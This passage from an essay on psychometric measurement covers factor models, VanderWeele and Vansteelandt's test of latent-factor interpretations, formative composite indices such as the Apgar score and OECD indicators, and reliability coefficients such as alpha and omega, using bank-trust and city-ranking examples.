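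This complicates the finding by De Duro and colleagues that cognitive and affective trust in language models correlated at 0.94. The two kinds of trust may be almost the same thing, or people may grow attached to systems they find competent and judge those systems more generously as a result. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, but surveying the same people repeatedly could help.

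Factor analysis can also find two factors when the items all depend on one variable. VanderWeele simulated 1,000 people's answers to six such items, with loadings of 0.9. He then cut off the answers so that three items registered differences only among people in the upper half and the other three only among people in the lower half. The statistical test overwhelmingly rejected one factor, while two factors fitted well. He suspects that this has happened with an optimism questionnaire whose three hopeful and three gloomy statements form separate factors, which some researchers have interpreted as independent constructs. Strongly disagreeing with "I rarely count on good things happening to me" shows that a person isn't a pessimist, but not how optimistic she is. A questionnaire that mixes trusting and suspicious statements could produce the same error, because a user who denies that a system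 is deceptive has not said how far she would rely on it.

### A test that can reject the causal reading

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) separates two claims that researchers often merge. The basic factor model, xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, describes how the answers, xᵢ, relate to a factor, η. The structural interpretation adds that anything that changes the answers does so by changing the factor, and that the answers themselves have no effects on anything later. Researchers can test the consequences of this second claim even though nobody observes the factor.

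Suppose the bank offers a randomly chosen half of its customers compensation for any money that the adviser loses. If the offer affects the answers only through the factor, and raises the factor by 0.5 standard deviations on average, each item should rise by 0.5 times its loading. The rises would be 0.40 for savings, 0.35 for advice, 0.30 for pension and 0.25 for mistakes. But compensation might well make customers more willing to hand over savings and no more willing to confess to shameful mistakes. If savings rose by 0.40 and mistakes by 0, the structural interpretation would be false, even if one factor had fitted the correlations well.

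VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove that the same condition must hold for every other variable, whether it is a treatment, an outcome or a mere correlate. For any two groups A and B, the quantity

(average of item i in A − average of item i in B) / λᵢ

must be equal for all items. The groups don't have to be random. For example, the bank could compare customers who later stayed with customers who left, even if rich customers both trust the adviser more and tend to stay. Under the structural interpretation, wealth too can be related to the answers only through the factor, so it cannot disturb the proportions.

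The test has two versions. The first estimates the loadings and then checks the condition. It needs at least three items and assumes that the unexplained parts of the answers are independent, so two items with nearly the same wording could lead it to reject a structural interpretation that is true. The second doesn't estimate loadings, so it avoids this assumption. It checks only whether the proportions between items stay the same from one comparison to the next. If average answers about advice differ half as much as those about savings between groups A and B, they must also differ half as much between A and C. This version therefore needs at least three groups. Both versions assume that average answers rise in a straight line with the factor and that respondents are independent of each other.

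VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire that has performed well in factor analyses. Kim and colleagues had earlier used it with 12,998 participants in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey. After adjustment for health, income, personality and other factors, people in the top third of scores were 0.74 times as likely to die in the next four years as people in the bottom third. When Kim and colleagues analysed the items separately, four had similar ratios, between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had a ratio of 0.98, which is almost no association.

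The first test, with 12,135 people grouped by whether they had died, gave a statistic of 57.25. If the structural interpretation were true, the expected value would be about 4, and the probability of a value this large by chance would be about 1 in 90 billion. The second test, with 10,362 people in four groups defined by survival and exercise, gave a statistic of 141.73, where about 8 would be expected. In samples this large, a test can reject a model because of trivial errors, but the discrepancy here is not trivial, because one item hardly predicts death at all while four others do.

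The result does not show whether the items reflect several attributes or whether some answers have effects of their own. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt don't think researchers should abandon the scale, since it may still be a reasonable summary of how satisfied people are. They also don't think dropping the fifth item would settle the matter, because the other four items' associations with mortality might fit a single attribute while their associations with some other outcome do not. They would accept a structural interpretation as a reasonable approximation only if it passed tests with many outcomes and treatments. Until then, they recommend also analysing the items separately, since a total score can predict an outcome even if only one of its items affects it.

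A factor structure can also change if the interpretation is false. If many banks began to offer compensation, and it affected only the savings and pension items, those two items would correlate more strongly than before because customers with compensation would differ on both from customers without it. A scale that once had one factor might then need two.

Scharowski and colleagues' ratings of chatbots would allow a similar check for trust in AI. The truthful chatbot scored 2.57 points higher than the one that gave false answers. If one structural factor lay behind the seven statements, the gap between the chatbots on each statement, divided by that statement's loading, would have to be the same for all seven. "I am familiar with the system" seems likely to break this pattern, because false answers make a chatbot less credible but not obviously less familiar.

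### Prediction or latent variables?

Revelle prefers to judge most scales by what they predict. He calls factors "convenient fictions", useful for organising correlations but no guide to causes. His main example uses people's answers about ten household tasks, such as shovelling snow and ironing, which fall into two almost unrelated groups of five. Within each group, one factor accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance in the total score, and the two totals correlated with the respondent's gender at 0.56 and 0.52. When he combined all ten items, a general factor accounted for only 15 per cent of the variance in the total, but the total's correlation with gender rose to 0.74.

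The reason is arithmetical. If k items correlate with an outcome at r_y on average, and with each other at r on average, their sum correlates with the outcome at

k × r_y / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Suppose ten items each correlate at 0.3 with whether customers stay at the bank. If the items correlate at 0.5 with each other, their total correlates at 0.40 with staying. If they correlate at only 0.1 with each other, the total correlates at 0.69 with staying, because each item adds more information that the others lack. An analyst who gets a clean factor by selecting items that correlate strongly with each other tends to discard that information.

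Revelle found a smaller advantage in personality data. He chose the weights using data from 2,000 people and tested them on 2,000 others. Five broad trait scores predicted people's ratings of their own health at 0.40, 27 narrower scores at 0.46, and the 20 best single items at 0.43. For exercise, the figures were 0.25, 0.33 and 0.33, respectively.

Borsboom and colleagues, whom Revelle quotes, call using prediction as a standard of validity "truly one of the most serious mistakes" in the theory of psychological measurement. Their objection is hard to answer for trust, because Revelle could check his predictions of gender against recorded data, but there is no record of people's trust. The bank could instead choose items that predict which customers deposit their savings. Those might include questions about income or free time, and the resulting scale could be very useful to the bank without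 measuring trust.

Psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's essay *Attack on the Pseudometricians*, published on Replication Index, defends latent variables against Revelle. Schimmack points out that measurement error is itself unobserved, so anyone who rejects all unobserved variables has to treat every answer as exact. His example is couples who report how often they had sex with each other. The true number is the same for both partners, but their reports typically correlate at about 0.6, so the reports must contain error. The obvious explanation for the correlation is the true number, which the researcher never observes.

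This is a good argument against rejecting latent variables in general, but it does not support any particular one. Everyone knows before seeing the couples' data that a single true number exists, but nobody knows this about trust. Schimmack says that psychometric analysis cannot reveal whether broad traits such as extraversion exist, and leaves that question to personality research. He and Revelle disagree less on this point than the tone of the essay suggests.

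Schimmack also accuses Borsboom of spreading fear of latent variables. He criticises Cramer and colleagues, who worked with Borsboom, for concluding from a plot of correlations that 240 personality items did not reflect five traits, when a model with five broad factors fits the data reasonably well. His complaint about judging a plot by eye is fair, though a good fit would not rule out a network either. But in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the earlier paper that Schimmack attacks most, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that latent variable models make sense only if the latent variables are real. They also accept a causal interpretation of differences between people, but warn that it does not automatically apply within one person. Even if trust explains why one customer agrees with all four items and another with none, a customer's four answers may not all rise together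 when she comes to trust her adviser more.

### The name is a hypothesis

Treating a factor's label as a finding is sometimes called the nominalistic fallacy. An analyst names the factor after the construct she set out to measure, and later researchers cite her study as evidence that the scale measures it. Calling the main factor in a set of AI safety benchmarks "safety" would be the same mistake if nobody had tested whether the factor measures safety.

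Researchers can, however, test whether a factor's name fits. Schimmack concedes that "Openness" and "Agreeableness" began as labels for factors, and describes how he and Payne checked two other names. Diener and colleagues had found one factor behind happiness and love, and another behind anger, fear, sadness and guilt or shame. They named the factors positive and negative affect, but had no direct evidence that pleasantness or unpleasantness was what the emotions in each group had in common. Payne and Schimmack repeated the study with added questions about pleasantness and unpleasantness, and the answers matched the factors.

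The bank could do something similar. Its four items might share a factor because customers trust the adviser, but customers who hate dealing with money would also willingly let her manage their savings, skip checking her advice and leave the pension to her. The bank could add direct questions about trust in the adviser and dislike of dealing with money, and see which answers correlate more strongly with the factor. It could also move some randomly chosen customers to an adviser they have never met and ask the four questions again. If their answers hardly changed, the factor would probably not be trust in a particular adviser.

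## When is an index a sum of separate parts, and who sets the weights?

A composite can be useful even if no single attribute underlies its components. Doctors and midwives can use the Apgar score to judge a baby's health immediately after birth without assuming that one hidden quantity causes all the signs they check. According to the NHS's *Apgar Score*, there are five signs: appearance (skin colour), pulse, grimace (reflexes), activity (muscle tone) and respiration. Each sign earns 0, 1 or 2 points, so the total ranges from 0 to 10.

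### Reflective and formative measures

In a reflective measure, the components are effects of the construct. If customers' trust in their adviser causes their answers to all four of the bank's questions, the answers should correlate. In a formative measure, the components make up the construct, so they need not correlate. Socio-economic status is a common example, because someone who inherits a fortune rises in status without becoming better educated.

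Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, trace the distinction to the sociologist H. M. Blalock in the 1960s, and say that interest in it grew rapidly after a 1991 paper by Bollen and Lennox. The usual formative index is a weighted sum:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here C is the index, the x's are the components and the w's are their weights. In the Apgar score every weight is 1. This equation has the construct on the left, as a result of the components, whereas the factor model has it on the right, as a cause of each answer.

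The difference matters most when somebody removes a component. Stenner, Stone and Burdick (2009), in *Indexing vs. Measuring*, point out that a thermometer can use another fluid instead of mercury and still measure temperature, but removing all electronic goods from a consumer price index changes what the index is about. Similarly, the bank could replace its savings item with another good item about trust, but an Apgar score without respiration would be a different score.

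Factor analysis is therefore the wrong tool for choosing the components of a formative index. Suppose that at one hospital the other four signs all correlate at 0.5, and respiration correlates with none of them. A single factor fits these correlations perfectly, with loadings of 0.71 for the four signs and 0 for respiration. The factor score gives respiration no weight, so a baby who isn't breathing but scores 2 on everything else gets the highest possible score. If the hospital drops respiration for its low loading, the remaining signs are more consistent with each other, as the bank's items were without the mistakes item, but the score no longer measures breathing.

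The signs in the Apgar score probably correlate in practice, since a shortage of oxygen can affect all of them, so someone could read the score as a reflective measure of that shortage. Its use doesn't depend on this reading, because a baby who isn't breathing needs help whatever the other signs are.

Correlations alone can't show whether a measure is formative or reflective. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, warns researchers not to call their measure formative just because its components correlate weakly, since they may have written bad reflective items. High correlations don't prove that a measure is reflective, because the components of a formative index can happen to correlate.

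The Functional Independence Measure rates how well patients manage activities such as bathing and climbing stairs. The ratings fit a standard model for reflective measures reasonably well, and researchers have interpreted them that way. Stenner and colleagues think this interpretation gets the causal order backwards, because therapists make patients more independent by helping them to walk and bathe again, rather than by raising a general independence that then improves their walking. A good way to classify a measure is therefore to imagine changing one component directly and consider whether the construct would change as a result.

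A formative index also needs a different kind of evidence. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* rules out agreement among the components as a criterion. It recommends checking whether the components cover the construct, whether each is relevant, whether any duplicate each other, how they relate to outside variables, and how much the results change if one is left out.

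*Assessing the postnatal condition* compares babies' Apgar signs one minute after birth with the number of interventions at five minutes. Chest movement correlated with interventions at 0.52, reflexes at 0.49, muscle tone at 0.46 and heart rate at 0.44, but skin colour only at 0.21. This weak correlation is a better reason to reconsider skin colour than a low factor loading would be, because the score is supposed to indicate the need for interventions. It isn't conclusive, since staff decide on interventions partly by looking at the same signs.

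The answer also depends on how people use the score. *Strengths and limitations of the Apgar score* considers three uses separately: finding babies who need resuscitation, predicting later outcomes, and following changes over the first minutes of life. It calls the score the best tool for the first use. *Review of the Reliability and Validity of the Apgar Score*, which draws on 505 articles, reports that staff no longer use the score to decide treatment in the delivery room, and warns that the score can bias research.

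Perceived trustworthiness may be formative too. If a person's judgement of it is made up of ability, benevolence and integrity, an analyst who drops integrity because it correlates weakly with the other two has changed the construct.

### Is a formative index a measurement?

Edwards thinks researchers should abandon formative measurement, partly because a total of unlike things is ambiguous. Survey designers would reject a question that asked a manager for one rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues, because nobody could tell what a middling answer meant. Adding up three separate ratings creates the same ambiguity. A baby with an Apgar score of 8 could have slightly weak reflexes and muscle tone or, in principle, not be breathing.

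He also objects that the usual formative model treats components as free of error. In a reflective measure, the unexplained part of each answer includes its measurement error. A weighted sum has no separate term for error, so if people misreport their parents' income, their socio-economic status score is wrong as well.

Another objection is that the components of an index shouldn't be called causes of the construct it measures. Income, for example, is part of socio-economic status as researchers define it, and a part of something can't also be its cause. If the construct is separate from its components, researchers should be able to measure it separately.

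The longest dispute concerns weights that researchers estimate from data. Some researchers treat the construct as more than the sum of its components, and add a term, ζ (zeta), for everything else that affects it:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₖxₖ + ζ

Bollen and Bauldry illustrate this with five questions from a 1991 American survey. Three asked about events, such as having been in hospital in the past year, and two asked how healthy people felt and how satisfied they were with their health. It makes sense that the events affect how healthy people think they are, and that this perception affects their answers to the last two questions.

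Researchers can't estimate the weights (the γ's, or gammas) from the components alone, because any set of weights is compatible with the correlations among the components. They have to add at least two measures of things that the construct affects, and the estimated weights depend on which measures they add. As a rough example, if the five Apgar signs were uncorrelated, the weights that best predicted interventions at five minutes would be proportional to each sign's correlation with those interventions, so chest movement would get 2.4 times the weight of skin colour. For interventions at ten minutes, the correlations are 0.42 for chest movement and 0.21 for skin colour, so the ratio falls to 2.0. The weights might change far more, under the same index name, if the outcome were further removed from the delivery room.

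This is interpretational confounding, where the data give a construct a different meaning from the one the researcher assigned to it. Partly because of this problem, Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, recommended reflective measures wherever possible. Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that the problem comes from wrong models. If hospital stays affect a person's use of medicines directly, as well as through their perceived health, a model that omits the direct effect will distort the weights. A correct model won't, and reflective models can be wrong too. In *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?*, Howell and colleagues answered that researchers usually can't detect such mistakes. Bagozzi (2007), in *On the meaning of formative measurement*, agreed with their recommendation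 but not with all their reasons.

Bollen is right that a correct model would solve the problem, but this is little help to a researcher who can't tell whether her model is correct.

*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) says that critics often confuse two kinds of formative component. The first kind is supposed to have a real effect on what is being measured, as hospital stays are supposed to affect perceived health. The second kind is part of a plain weighted sum and has no such effect, so its coefficient is simply a weight. Bollen and Bauldry describe these composites as a matter of convenience.

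The Apgar score is a weighted sum whose weights were fixed in advance. They do not depend on the choice of outcome, so the dispute about estimation does not affect the score, but Edwards's objections about ambiguity and error still apply. If a construct is only a combination of its components, he recommends leaving it out and analysing the components jointly. For a construct that is more than that, he recommends measuring each component with several reflective items and adding general items, such as "In general, I am satisfied with my job".

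Stenner and colleagues propose the simpler solution of calling such a composite an index and keeping the word "measure" for reflective scores. On this view, an index is a summary that may be useful without measuring anything beyond its components. For example, a score used to identify babies who need help has no true weight for pulse, but researchers can show that the score misses some of these babies or that another set of weights would miss fewer.

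### From a framework to comparable scores

Governments and international bodies publish many such indices, usually to rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for building them. The first is to develop a framework that defines the concept and its parts. The framework should be based on what is worth measuring rather than on what data are available. It should also separate causes from results. For example, an index of innovation performance shouldn't add research spending to the number of new products, because a country could then score well by spending heavily on research that produced no new products.

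The builders then select data, fill gaps and examine how the components correlate. The OECD handbook recommends factor analysis and principal component analysis for exploring the data. But it lists as a weakness that both methods minimise the contribution of components that don't correlate with the others.

The next step is normalisation, which puts components with different units on a common scale. Suppose a government wants to rank cities as places to live, and one component is the average journey time to work. Min–max normalisation gives the worst city 0 and the best 100, and spaces the rest in proportion. Five cities with journey times of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 minutes get 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. If a sixth city with a journey time of 120 minutes is added, the original five get 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80. Their journey times haven't changed, but the gap between the best and worst of them has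 shrunk from 100 points to 20, so journey time now has much less effect on how these five rank.

Standardising gives every component a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but cities with extreme values still have a large effect. Replacing values with ranks removes that effect but discards the difference between a narrow lead and a large one.

### Weights and influence

The weights in a formula, or nominal weights, don't show how much each component affects the result. Edwards gives the formula for the variance of a weighted sum, which for two components is

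V(C) = w₁²V(x₁) + w₂²V(x₂) + 2w₁w₂Cov(x₁, x₂)

Suppose air quality and journeys to work each have a weight of 0.5 and are uncorrelated. Air scores have a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400), and journey scores have a standard deviation of 5 (a variance of 25). The variance of the index is 0.25 × 400 + 0.25 × 25, or 106.25, and air quality accounts for 94 per cent of it. The ranking would be almost entirely a ranking by air quality, even though the government could truthfully say that both have equal weights.

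Standardising the components removes this difference but not the effect of correlations between them. If three standardised components have equal weights, and the first two correlate with each other at 0.8 but not with the third, then the first two each correlate with the total at 0.84 and the third at only 0.47. The third would need 1.8 times the weight of each of the others for all three to correlate equally with the total.

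Equal influence isn't always the right aim, however. Safe drinking water is essential even if every city's water is equally safe and so has no influence on the ranking. The combined influence of correlated components may also be justified. The OECD handbook cites an index of countries' readiness for electronic business, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88. Including both counts one thing twice only if the framework doesn't treat them as different aspects of readiness.

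The most common choice is equal weights, but weighting components equally can give the parts of an index unequal weights. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index has four parts with two components each, so equal weights for the eight components give each part a quarter of the total. If the part on recent innovations had two more components, it would make up 40 per cent of the total and the other three 20 per cent each, even if no one had decided that recent innovations mattered more.

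Builders can instead get weights from factor analysis, opinion polls or experts. Each expert may receive a budget of points to divide among the components, which is hard with more than about a dozen. In the "benefit of the doubt" method, the data determine a separate set of weights for each country. The OECD handbook concludes that, whatever the method, "weights are essentially value judgements". *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* similarly describes formative models as "measurement by fiat", because an analyst or some other authority decides what counts. A city index therefore needs someone who can defend its weights to the people it ranks.

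### Compensation between components

Aggregation is the step that combines the weighted components. Suppose city A scores 90 for air, 90 for transport, 90 for housing and 10 for drinking water, while city B scores 65 for each. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum divided by four, is 70 for A and 65 for B. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product:

(90 × 90 × 90 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 52

For B it is still 65. So A ranks first with one formula and B with the other, although the data and weights are the same.

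The formulas differ in how far a good score on one component can compensate for a bad score on another. In an arithmetic mean with equal weights, one more point for air always makes up for one point less for water. A developer who averages an AI model's accuracy and safety scores likewise assumes that a point of accuracy makes up for a point of safety. In a geometric mean, the trade-off depends on the current scores. For city A, a point for water is worth about nine for air, because its air score is nine times as high. Raising water from 10 to 20 would increase A's geometric mean from 52 to 62, whereas raising air from 90 to 100 would increase it only to 53. Either change would increase the arithmetic mean to 72.5. A geometric mean therefore gives a city more reason to improve its lowest score.

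In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme changed how its Human Development Index combines the sub-indices for health, education and income. It replaced their arithmetic mean with their geometric mean, so that a country could no longer fully make up for poor health with high income. The programme also replaced some of the underlying data that year, so the new formula alone doesn't explain how countries moved in the ranking.

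The new formula also lowered the value of longer lives relative to income in countries that are healthy but poor, which is a value judgement that some people would reject. Suppose a country scores 0.9 for health, 0.6 for education and 0.3 for income. The old formula gives 0.60 and the new one about 0.55. A small gain in income raises the index by as much as an equal gain in health under the old formula, but by three times as much under the new one.

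A geometric mean also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. If the government added 100 points to every score, the arithmetic means would rise to 170 and 165, and A would stay ahead. The geometric means would become 165.7 and 165, so A would move ahead on that formula too. Ratings from 1 to 7 have no natural zero, so a geometric mean of questionnaire answers is hard to justify.

Even a geometric mean allows some compensation. For cases where none is acceptable, the OECD handbook suggests a method that compares places on each component and records only which did better. But city A beats B on three of the four components, so with equal weights this method would rank A first, despite its poor water. The method prevents a large surplus on one component from making up for a deficit on another, but it ignores the size of the deficit. If unsafe water should disqualify a city, the index needs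 a minimum standard for water.

### Sensitivity analysis

The OECD handbook recommends recalculating an index under other reasonable choices. Uncertainty analysis shows how much the scores and ranks vary, and sensitivity analysis shows which choices cause most of the variation.

City A leads city B if the weight of water is below 31 per cent with the arithmetic mean, or below 15 per cent with the geometric mean. Suppose the government considers any weight from 10 to 40 per cent reasonable and has no preference between the formulas. If a computer picks weights evenly from that range, A comes first in 71 per cent of the arithmetic versions and 16 per cent of the geometric ones, or 43 per cent overall. The government therefore has no good grounds for announcing that either city is better, in large part because the ranking depends on the formula.

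A stable ranking would not show that the index measured quality of life, because every version would use the same four components. If the framework had left out crime, changing the weights or formula would not reveal the omission. The handbook also advises builders to let readers break an index down into its components, which here would show them that city A's water scores 10.

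## What does a reliability coefficient show?

A reliability coefficient estimates the share of the variance in scores that isn't random error, whereas sensitivity analysis shows how much a score depends on its builders' choices. In theory, researchers would measure reliability by giving people the same test twice under identical conditions and correlating the two sets of scores, because that correlation equals the share they want to know. But the bank's customers would remember the four questions about their adviser the second time, so the bank usually has to estimate reliability from one set of answers.

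### Alpha and omega

The most common estimate is Cronbach's alpha. For a total X of k items, the formula is

α = k/(k − 1) × (sum of the covariances between different items) / V(X)

where V(X) is the variance of the total. The six correlations between the adviser items add up to 2.51. Each pair counts twice in the variance of a sum, which makes 5.02, and the items' own variances add 4. So V(X) is 9.02, and alpha is 4/3 × 5.02/9.02, or 0.74.

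Random errors in different answers are unrelated, so the 5.02 that the items share can't be random error. Each item's own variance of 1 is part error and part reliable, but the correlations don't show how much is which. In alpha, the reliable part of each item's variance is estimated as the average covariance between items, here 0.42. Adding this to 5.02 once for each of the four items gives 6.69, which is 74 per cent of the total variance of 9.02.

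The estimate is exact only if the difference between true scores (averages over endless repetitions) on any two items is the same for everyone, which makes all the covariances between items equal. Sijtsma (2009), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach’s Alpha*, calls this condition unrealistic. When the condition doesn't hold, alpha is lower than the reliability, provided that errors in different answers are unrelated.

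McDonald's omega uses the factor loadings instead:

ω = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / V(X)

The adviser loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 2.6, so omega is 6.76/9.02, or 0.75. This version of omega allows items to have different loadings but assumes that one factor explains all the correlations between them. It also treats anything specific to a single item as error, even if customers would answer that item the same way every time.

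With a reliability of 0.74, individual customers' scores are quite uncertain. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability), or 0.51 standard deviations here. Two customers' scores would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Sijtsma adds that this formula assumes the test is equally accurate for everyone, and he recommends tests with many items and a reliability close to 1 for decisions about individuals.

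### A high alpha without a single construct

Suppose a questionnaire has six items about trust in the adviser and six about interest in football. Items on the same subject correlate at 0.6, and items on different subjects don't correlate at all. There are 30 pairs of items on the same subject, so the covariances add up to 30 × 2 × 0.6, or 36. The variance of the total is 12 + 36, or 48, and alpha is

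12/11 × 36/48 = 0.82

Many researchers would report that as good reliability, and the total would be reliable. But a customer who trusts her adviser and hates football could get the same score as one who distrusts his adviser and loves football.

With standardised items, alpha depends only on the number of items and their average correlation, r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation across all 66 pairs of items in the questionnaire is 0.27. Twelve items that all correlated at 0.27 would have the same alpha as the questionnaire, although a single factor would explain their correlations. Sijtsma constructed three six-item tests, with one, two and three factors respectively, and all three had an alpha of 0.533. He also kept a single factor and reduced the correlations from 0.6 to 0.04, which lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.20, so a low alpha doesn't show that a test measures several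 things either.

Adding items raises alpha even if the items have little in common. Forty items that correlate at only 0.1 have an alpha of 0.82. In *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, Cortina (1993) calculated alpha for tests with three unrelated dimensions. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of rating scales, reports these values as 0.28 for six items and 0.64 for eighteen. Longer tests are more reliable because chance errors partly cancel out, but the increase in alpha doesn't show whether the items measure the same thing.

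Adding a reworded copy of a question can raise alpha while making the score a worse measure of the common factor. Suppose the bank again adds its reworded version of the mistakes item, which correlates at 0.80 with the original. Alpha rises from 0.74 to 0.79, whereas a new item with the same loading of 0.5 but different content would have raised it only to 0.75. But the share of the total's variance that comes from the common factor falls from 75 to 70 per cent, because willingness to confess mistakes now counts twice. The dementia review suggests treating an alpha above 0.90 as a possible sign of redundant items.

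### How much of the total is one thing?

Revelle and Zinbarg (2009), in *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the GLB*, recommend a coefficient that addresses this problem more directly. It requires a model with a general factor, which affects every item, and group factors, which affect only some. Hierarchical omega is the share of the total's variance that comes from the general factor:

ωₕ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)² / V(X)

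Here the g's are the items' loadings on the general factor. Omega total, ωₜ, also includes the variance from the group factors. For the questionnaire about trust and football, omega total is 0.90 and hierarchical omega is 0.

Real questionnaires usually fall between these extremes. Suppose the bank replaces the football items with six about the adviser's warmth, which correlate at 0.3 with the trust items. Items within each group still correlate at 0.6. If the general factor affects both groups equally, every item has a loading of √0.3, or 0.55, on the general factor and the same loading on its own group factor. The variance of the total score is 69.6, made up of 12 from the items themselves, 36 from pairs within the groups and 21.6 from pairs across them. The general factor accounts for 12² × 0.3, or 43.2, of this variance.

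| Coefficient | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 12/11 × 57.6/69.6 | 0.90 |
| Omega total | (43.2 + 21.6)/69.6 | 0.93 |
| Hierarchical omega | 43.2/69.6 | 0.62 |

So a reported reliability of 0.90 would be correct, but 38 per cent of the variance in the total would come from something other than what all twelve items share. The general factor's share, 0.62, is calculated by assuming that the factor affects both groups of items equally. With only two groups, the correlations can't show whether it does, and a different assumption would change the 0.62.

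Hierarchical omega is the relevant figure when someone publishes a single number under a single name, because readers will assume that people with higher scores have more of one attribute. If the aim is only to predict an outcome, Revelle and Zinbarg consider omega total more relevant, since group factors can help with prediction. Different coefficients can give very different values for the same scale. Revelle and Garner report an alpha of 0.77 for the ten household tasks, although the general factor accounted for only 15 per cent of the total's variance.

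Even a high hierarchical omega doesn't identify the general factor, which might be no more than a tendency to agree with statements.

### Repeating the test and changing the rater

Alpha and omega measure internal consistency, or agreement among items that people answer at one sitting. They miss errors that move all the answers together. If a customer fills in the questionnaire on a day when her adviser happens to bring good news, all her answers may be unusually high. Alpha counts this as reliable variance because the items agree.

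Test–retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, and it would reveal the effect of the good news. But it doesn't detect errors that recur, such as when the same word misleads a customer both times. It can also count real change as error, since a customer whose adviser loses her savings between the two surveys should give different answers. Revelle and Zinbarg therefore consider stability a sensible standard for lasting traits, but recommend internal consistency for passing states such as a mood.

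Internal consistency and retest coefficients can differ considerably. Revelle and Garner analysed the answers of 472 people who took a personality questionnaire twice, several weeks apart. The nine impulsivity items had an alpha of 0.52 and a retest correlation of 0.72. Each item can be stable for reasons that the other items don't share, and alpha counts that stability as error. Rotter's trust scale had a retest correlation lower than its internal consistency, perhaps partly because some people's trust had changed in the seven months between the two tests.

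Inter-rater reliability is agreement between people who score the same thing independently. Suppose one midwife gives generous Apgar scores and another gives strict ones. The generous midwife scores all five signs higher, which can increase alpha when both midwives' babies are analysed together. Having both midwives score the same babies would expose this difference, but not a mistake they share, such as a wrong rule learned on the same training course.

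### Should researchers abandon alpha?

Sijtsma objects to alpha partly because better estimates exist. In his example, 828 people answered eight questions about coping with smells from a nearby factory. Alpha was 0.78, but the greatest lower bound, the smallest reliability consistent with the covariances, was 0.85. He recommends the greatest lower bound but warns that it can be too high in samples below about 1,000 or for tests with more than about ten items.

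Revelle and Zinbarg prefer omega total, which was higher than the greatest lower bound in seven of their nine data sets. But a higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. For Sijtsma's artificial six-item test with one factor, they report an omega total of 0.561 and an alpha of 0.533, although they say the two are equal when a test has only one factor. Their omega total therefore seems slightly too high in this case.

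McNeish (2017), in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here*, argues for moving away from alpha, which he says rests on unrealistic assumptions. Savalei and Reise (2019), in *Don't Forget the Model in Your Model-based Reliability Coefficients*, list his preferred alternatives as one-factor omega, omega total and the greatest lower bound. Raykov and Marcoulides (2017), in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We Still Need You!*, reply that alpha is dependable under certain conditions.

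For many one-factor scales, alpha and omega differ little. Alpha is less than 0.01 below omega for the adviser items, even though their loadings are quite different. But with loadings of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, alpha would be 0.47 and omega 0.53.

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, defend the use of a lower bound on practical grounds. Test developers want to report high reliability because publishers and health insurers may require it. A slightly low estimate protects against too much optimism. But researchers also use reliability to estimate how strongly two attributes would correlate if their measures contained no error. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so underestimating the reliabilities makes the corrected correlation too high. If two scales correlate at 0.50 and each has a reliability of 0.85, the corrected correlation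 is 0.59. With an underestimate of 0.78 for each, it becomes 0.64.

Critics also say that alpha can exceed reliability when errors in different answers correlate. Whether this happens with the bank's reworded item depends on the definition of error. Alpha is 0.79, but if reliability means the share of variance due to the common factor, it is only 0.70. Sijtsma and Pfadt instead define reliability as repeatability. On that definition, a customer's lasting reluctance to admit mistakes is part of the true score, so alpha does not overestimate reliability.

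*A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* quotes Cronbach's preferred interpretation of alpha, as an estimate of the correlation between two tests with items drawn at random from the same pool. He later dismissed the estimate's small downward error as "of no consequence".

Alpha does not test whether a score measures one construct under any of these positions. Sijtsma's *Delimiting coefficient alpha from internal consistency and unidimensionality* treats that as a question of validity. For someone deciding whether a total should be called "trust", the difference between 0.90 and 0.62 in the warmth example matters much more than the difference between 0.74 and 0.75 for the adviser items.

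### Reliability without correlated components

A formative index needs a different check, because its components don't have to correlate. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the deliberately absurd example of adding together shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three hardly correlate, so alpha would be close to 0. But if each measurement gave nearly the same result when repeated, the reliability of the total would be close to 1.

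Suppose a city index has four uncorrelated components with equal variances and weights, and measurement error accounts for 10 per cent of the variance of each. Its alpha is 0, but if officials measured every component again under the same conditions, with independent errors, the two sets of index scores would correlate at 0.90. If one component is air quality, adding a second measure of it could raise alpha, but would also give air quality more weight.

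Stability over repeated measurement is therefore the relevant check, provided the interval is short enough that what is being measured hasn't changed. A baby's Apgar score may rise between one and five minutes after birth because she has started to breathe, so a low correlation between the two scores wouldn't show that the score was unreliable. A better test is to have two midwives score each baby independently at the same moment.

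## Which tests show that a score measures what its name says?

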